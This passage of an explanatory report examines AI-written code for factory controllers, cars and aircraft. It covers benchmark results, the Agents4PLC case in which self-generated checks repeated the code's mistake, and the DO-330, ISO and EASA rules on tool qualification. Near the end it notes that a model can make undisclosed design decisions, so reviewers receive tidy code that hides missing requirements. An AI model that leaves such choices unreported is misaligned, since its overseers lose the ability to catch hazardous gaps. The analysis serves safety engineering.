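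The program could have avoided the fault by waiting until a sensor confirmed the grip. This is a cautious option, like calling `fsync` before every rename. A model that always writes in this wait doesn't need information about a particular gripper's speed, at least where a suitable sensor exists.

Adding automatic checks did not reliably help. Kim and colleagues adapted four published methods that have a model write a program and then compile, test or formally verify it. With GPT-5.5, these methods solved between 0% and 12.5% of the hard motion cases, compared with 22.9% for GPT-5.5 alone in the same experiment. On hard handling tasks, one of the methods solved 31.2%, compared with 28.7% for GPT-5.5 alone.

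A failure by one of these methods, Agents4PLC, shows how a check can repeat the code's mistake. Agents4PLC generated a program to hand a workpiece to a receiving device. The program waited for the device to confirm receipt before letting go of the workpiece, but the device could confirm receipt only after the program let go, so nothing happened. Agents4PLC had also generated the properties it used to check the program, and these contained the same mistake, so the program passed. Safety standards require independent verification for the most critical software for this sort of reason, and a second answer from the same model may not be very independent.

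These results probably understate what current tools can do. Stronger models have come out since, and a coding agent that could run the simulator would see the lift rise without its load and could correct the program. However, nobody has compared the simulated plants with measurements from physical equipment, so passing the benchmark would not show that a program is safe in a factory.

The tasks also show how little of this knowledge may be in public code. Kim and colleagues derived them from 2,201 project files, electrical drawings, manuals and other industry documents, which they can't publish because the material is confidential. DO-178C and its companion documents aren't free, so models may know them mainly from summaries and discussions.

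### AI-written code for cars and aircraft

In *Generating Automotive Code* (2025), a model wrote functions for adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a distance from the one ahead. A framework checked each attempt without running it, then in a simulation where the leading car behaved randomly so that the model couldn't tailor its code to one scenario. The three resulting functions kept a distance of about 10 metres and never braked harder than the permitted 5 m/s², even in emergencies.

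This meets the experiment's requirements, but whether those two limits keep a car safe depends on what else is in it. Suppose both cars are travelling at speed *v*, 10 metres apart, and the one in front brakes at 8 m/s². Even if the car behind reacts instantly and brakes at 5 m/s², it needs *v*²/10 − *v*²/16 more metres to stop, which exceeds 10 metres at any speed above about 59 km/h. Cruise control normally leaves harder braking to the driver or to a separate emergency system. A function with these limits is acceptable only if one of them is ready to act, and a model can't learn that from the two limits alone.

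*Comparative Analysis of the Code Generated by Popular Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2025) tested general-purpose models on MISRA's rules for C++, which exclude risky features of the language. None reliably followed all the rules, but each corrected the violation that the researchers pointed out. These ordinary coding failures are probably the easiest kind to deal with, because the rules are written down and checking programs can find many of the violations. According to *Survey of GenAI for Automotive Software Development* (2025), researchers have also had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 Turbo write C code to MISRA's rules from free text or formal specifications.

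Some aircraft research uses AI models for the steps around coding. In *Supporting Software Formal Verification with Large Language Models* (2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet and ChatGPT translated written requirements into assertions that a verification program could check. The test programs included an integrator from flight software and a monitor that compares three redundant signals. If a requirement is wrong, a correct translation of it will be wrong too. *Enabling Digital Transformation in Aerospace* (2026) uses specially trained models to write the high-level and low-level requirements themselves. If one model writes both the requirements and the code, an assumption it has missed can be absent from both, even though every link between them is intact.

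None of these experiments deliberately withholds a rule that an expert in the field would know, so they can't show how often models miss such rules. *PLCWorld* would be a good basis for a test in which researchers delete the gripper's response times from the specification and count how many programs still wait for the sensor.

### AI as a tool and AI in the product

Regulators treat an AI system that helps to write brake software very differently from one that operates the brakes. When AI only helps to write the software, the finished product can be a conventional program that people can read and test, but when AI operates the brakes, its behaviour in service must also be safe. The technical report TR 5469 (2024), from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, covers both uses and lists them separately. A more detailed series, TS 22440, will cover AI that helps to "design, develop and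 verify" safety functions, according to the project description from BSI, the British standards body.

For aircraft, rules for development tools already exist in DO-330, a companion to DO-178C. A tool needs qualification if it replaces or automates a required step and nobody verifies its output in the usual way. The purpose is to give at least as much confidence as the step it replaces. Five levels, of which TQL-1 is the strictest, depend on what the tool could do wrong:

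| What the tool does | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Produces part of the aircraft's software, so it could insert an error | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| Automates a check and also justifies leaving out other work | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Could fail to detect an error, but justifies leaving out nothing else | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

A language model that writes Level A code would need TQL-1 if its output were not fully checked. Its developers would have to state requirements for the model and show that it meets them. It is hard to see how they could do this for a model that can produce almost any program from almost any prompt. In a paper on its approach to AI, EASA similarly observes that requirements may not fully describe the behaviour of systems that learn from data.

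A company can avoid qualification by verifying everything the model writes, as it would for a human programmer. Similarly, the 2025 edition of MISRA's C rules treats AI-generated code like handwritten code, according to DEVOPSdigest's *Parasoft Expedites Support for New MISRA C:2025 Compliance Standard*, a press release from Parasoft, which sells checking tools. Conventional generators that translate diagrams into C can have some of the advisory rules waived. Parasoft attributes the difference to language models being less predictable than those generators.

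Aviation authorities' newer AI rules mostly cover AI in the product. EASA opened its first consultation on an AI regulation in November 2025 (AIN, *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, 2025). The proposal covers systems that learn from data, and EASA plans to extend it to generative AI later (Avionics and Testing Innovations, *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*). EASA (2026) then consulted until August on a broader technical paper that includes operations where the human user is remote or absent.

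The FAA's 2024 roadmap emphasised treating AI as a tool rather than a human, The Air Current reported. *BWB and AI* (2026), an analysis by the consultancy JDA Solutions, found no FAA rule or circular for assessing an aircraft designed with AI and concluded that the design has to meet the existing requirements. The FAA's 2025 policy on generative AI, *Use of Generative AI Tools and Services*, applies to the agency's own employees and contractors.

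More specific rules for tools are coming. According to slides from ELISA (2026), a project that promotes Linux in safety-critical systems, the draft of ISO 22440 has an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools. The slides also list a new aviation standard, ED-324/ARP6983, as due for publication at the end of 2026.

For cars, ISO 26262 has a team first consider whether a fault in the tool could put an error into the product or leave one undetected, and then how likely the rest of the process is to catch that error. If this is very likely, the tool needs no qualification. For an AI tool, the likelihood depends on the kind of error. Later tests would probably catch a wrong formula in the brake function, but they could easily miss the missing check on the age of a reading. In the United States, car makers certify their own vehicles, so they would normally make this judgement without prior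 approval from the road-safety authority.

Medical-device makers in the United States have also long had to consider the tools they use to design, build and test a device's software. The Food and Drug Administration's 2002 general guidance on software validation covers these tools and allows the approach to vary widely from one tool to another.

### Do strict requirements make AI safer to use?

A certified project writes down much of what ordinary projects leave unwritten, so a model can read it. The requirements are explicit, each has a test, and reviewers can see which requirement a piece of code is supposed to serve. Some evidence suggests that this helps. Agents solved noticeably more tasks when Gloaguen and colleagues had the descriptions rewritten more precisely. GPT-5.5 scored 84% on the easier factory tasks with complete specifications and a single attempt, which is also encouraging.

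But complete requirements are not enough. The same model failed three quarters of the hard cases, even though their specifications were equally complete. In Dente and colleagues' experiment, agents wrote programs that worked less well as the number of structural rules increased.

The other view is that reviewers may approve plausible code, and that a company may gradually lose the people who would have noticed what was missing. Developers discover some requirements by writing code. A programmer who writes the brake function must decide how it should handle a late reading, and may then ask how late a reading can be. A model can make this decision without mentioning it. The reviewer receives tidy code with complete links and full coverage, and has less reason to ask how late a reading can be.

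The evidence for this view is indirect. EASA warns that people may trust AI output too much, but it means operators, not code reviewers. At Amazon, an engineer followed advice that an AI tool had taken from an outdated wiki. By contrast, the maintainers in METR's study rejected many AI patches that had passed the tests, so experts don't simply approve whatever looks right. But those maintainers had worked on the projects themselves. Engineers who have only ever reviewed a model's code could end up like the second group in Naur's compiler example, which had the documentation but lacked the authors' understanding.

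Strict requirements probably make it safer to have AI turn a correct requirement into code, because a mistake at that stage conflicts with the written requirement. But they protect much less against a missing requirement, which is where losing experienced engineers would do the most harm.

DO-178C's derived requirements are already a suitable place to record decisions a model makes on its own. A team could have the model list every choice that the requirements did not settle, as Wu's AssumptionMiner does, and treat those that add behaviour as derived requirements for the safety assessors to review. However, the list would be long. Wu's login example had at least five unstated assumptions in fewer than a dozen lines, and at that rate a program of 10,000 lines would have more than 4,000. Most would be harmless, so someone who knows the aircraft well would first have to pick out those that concern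 timing, hardware or other systems.
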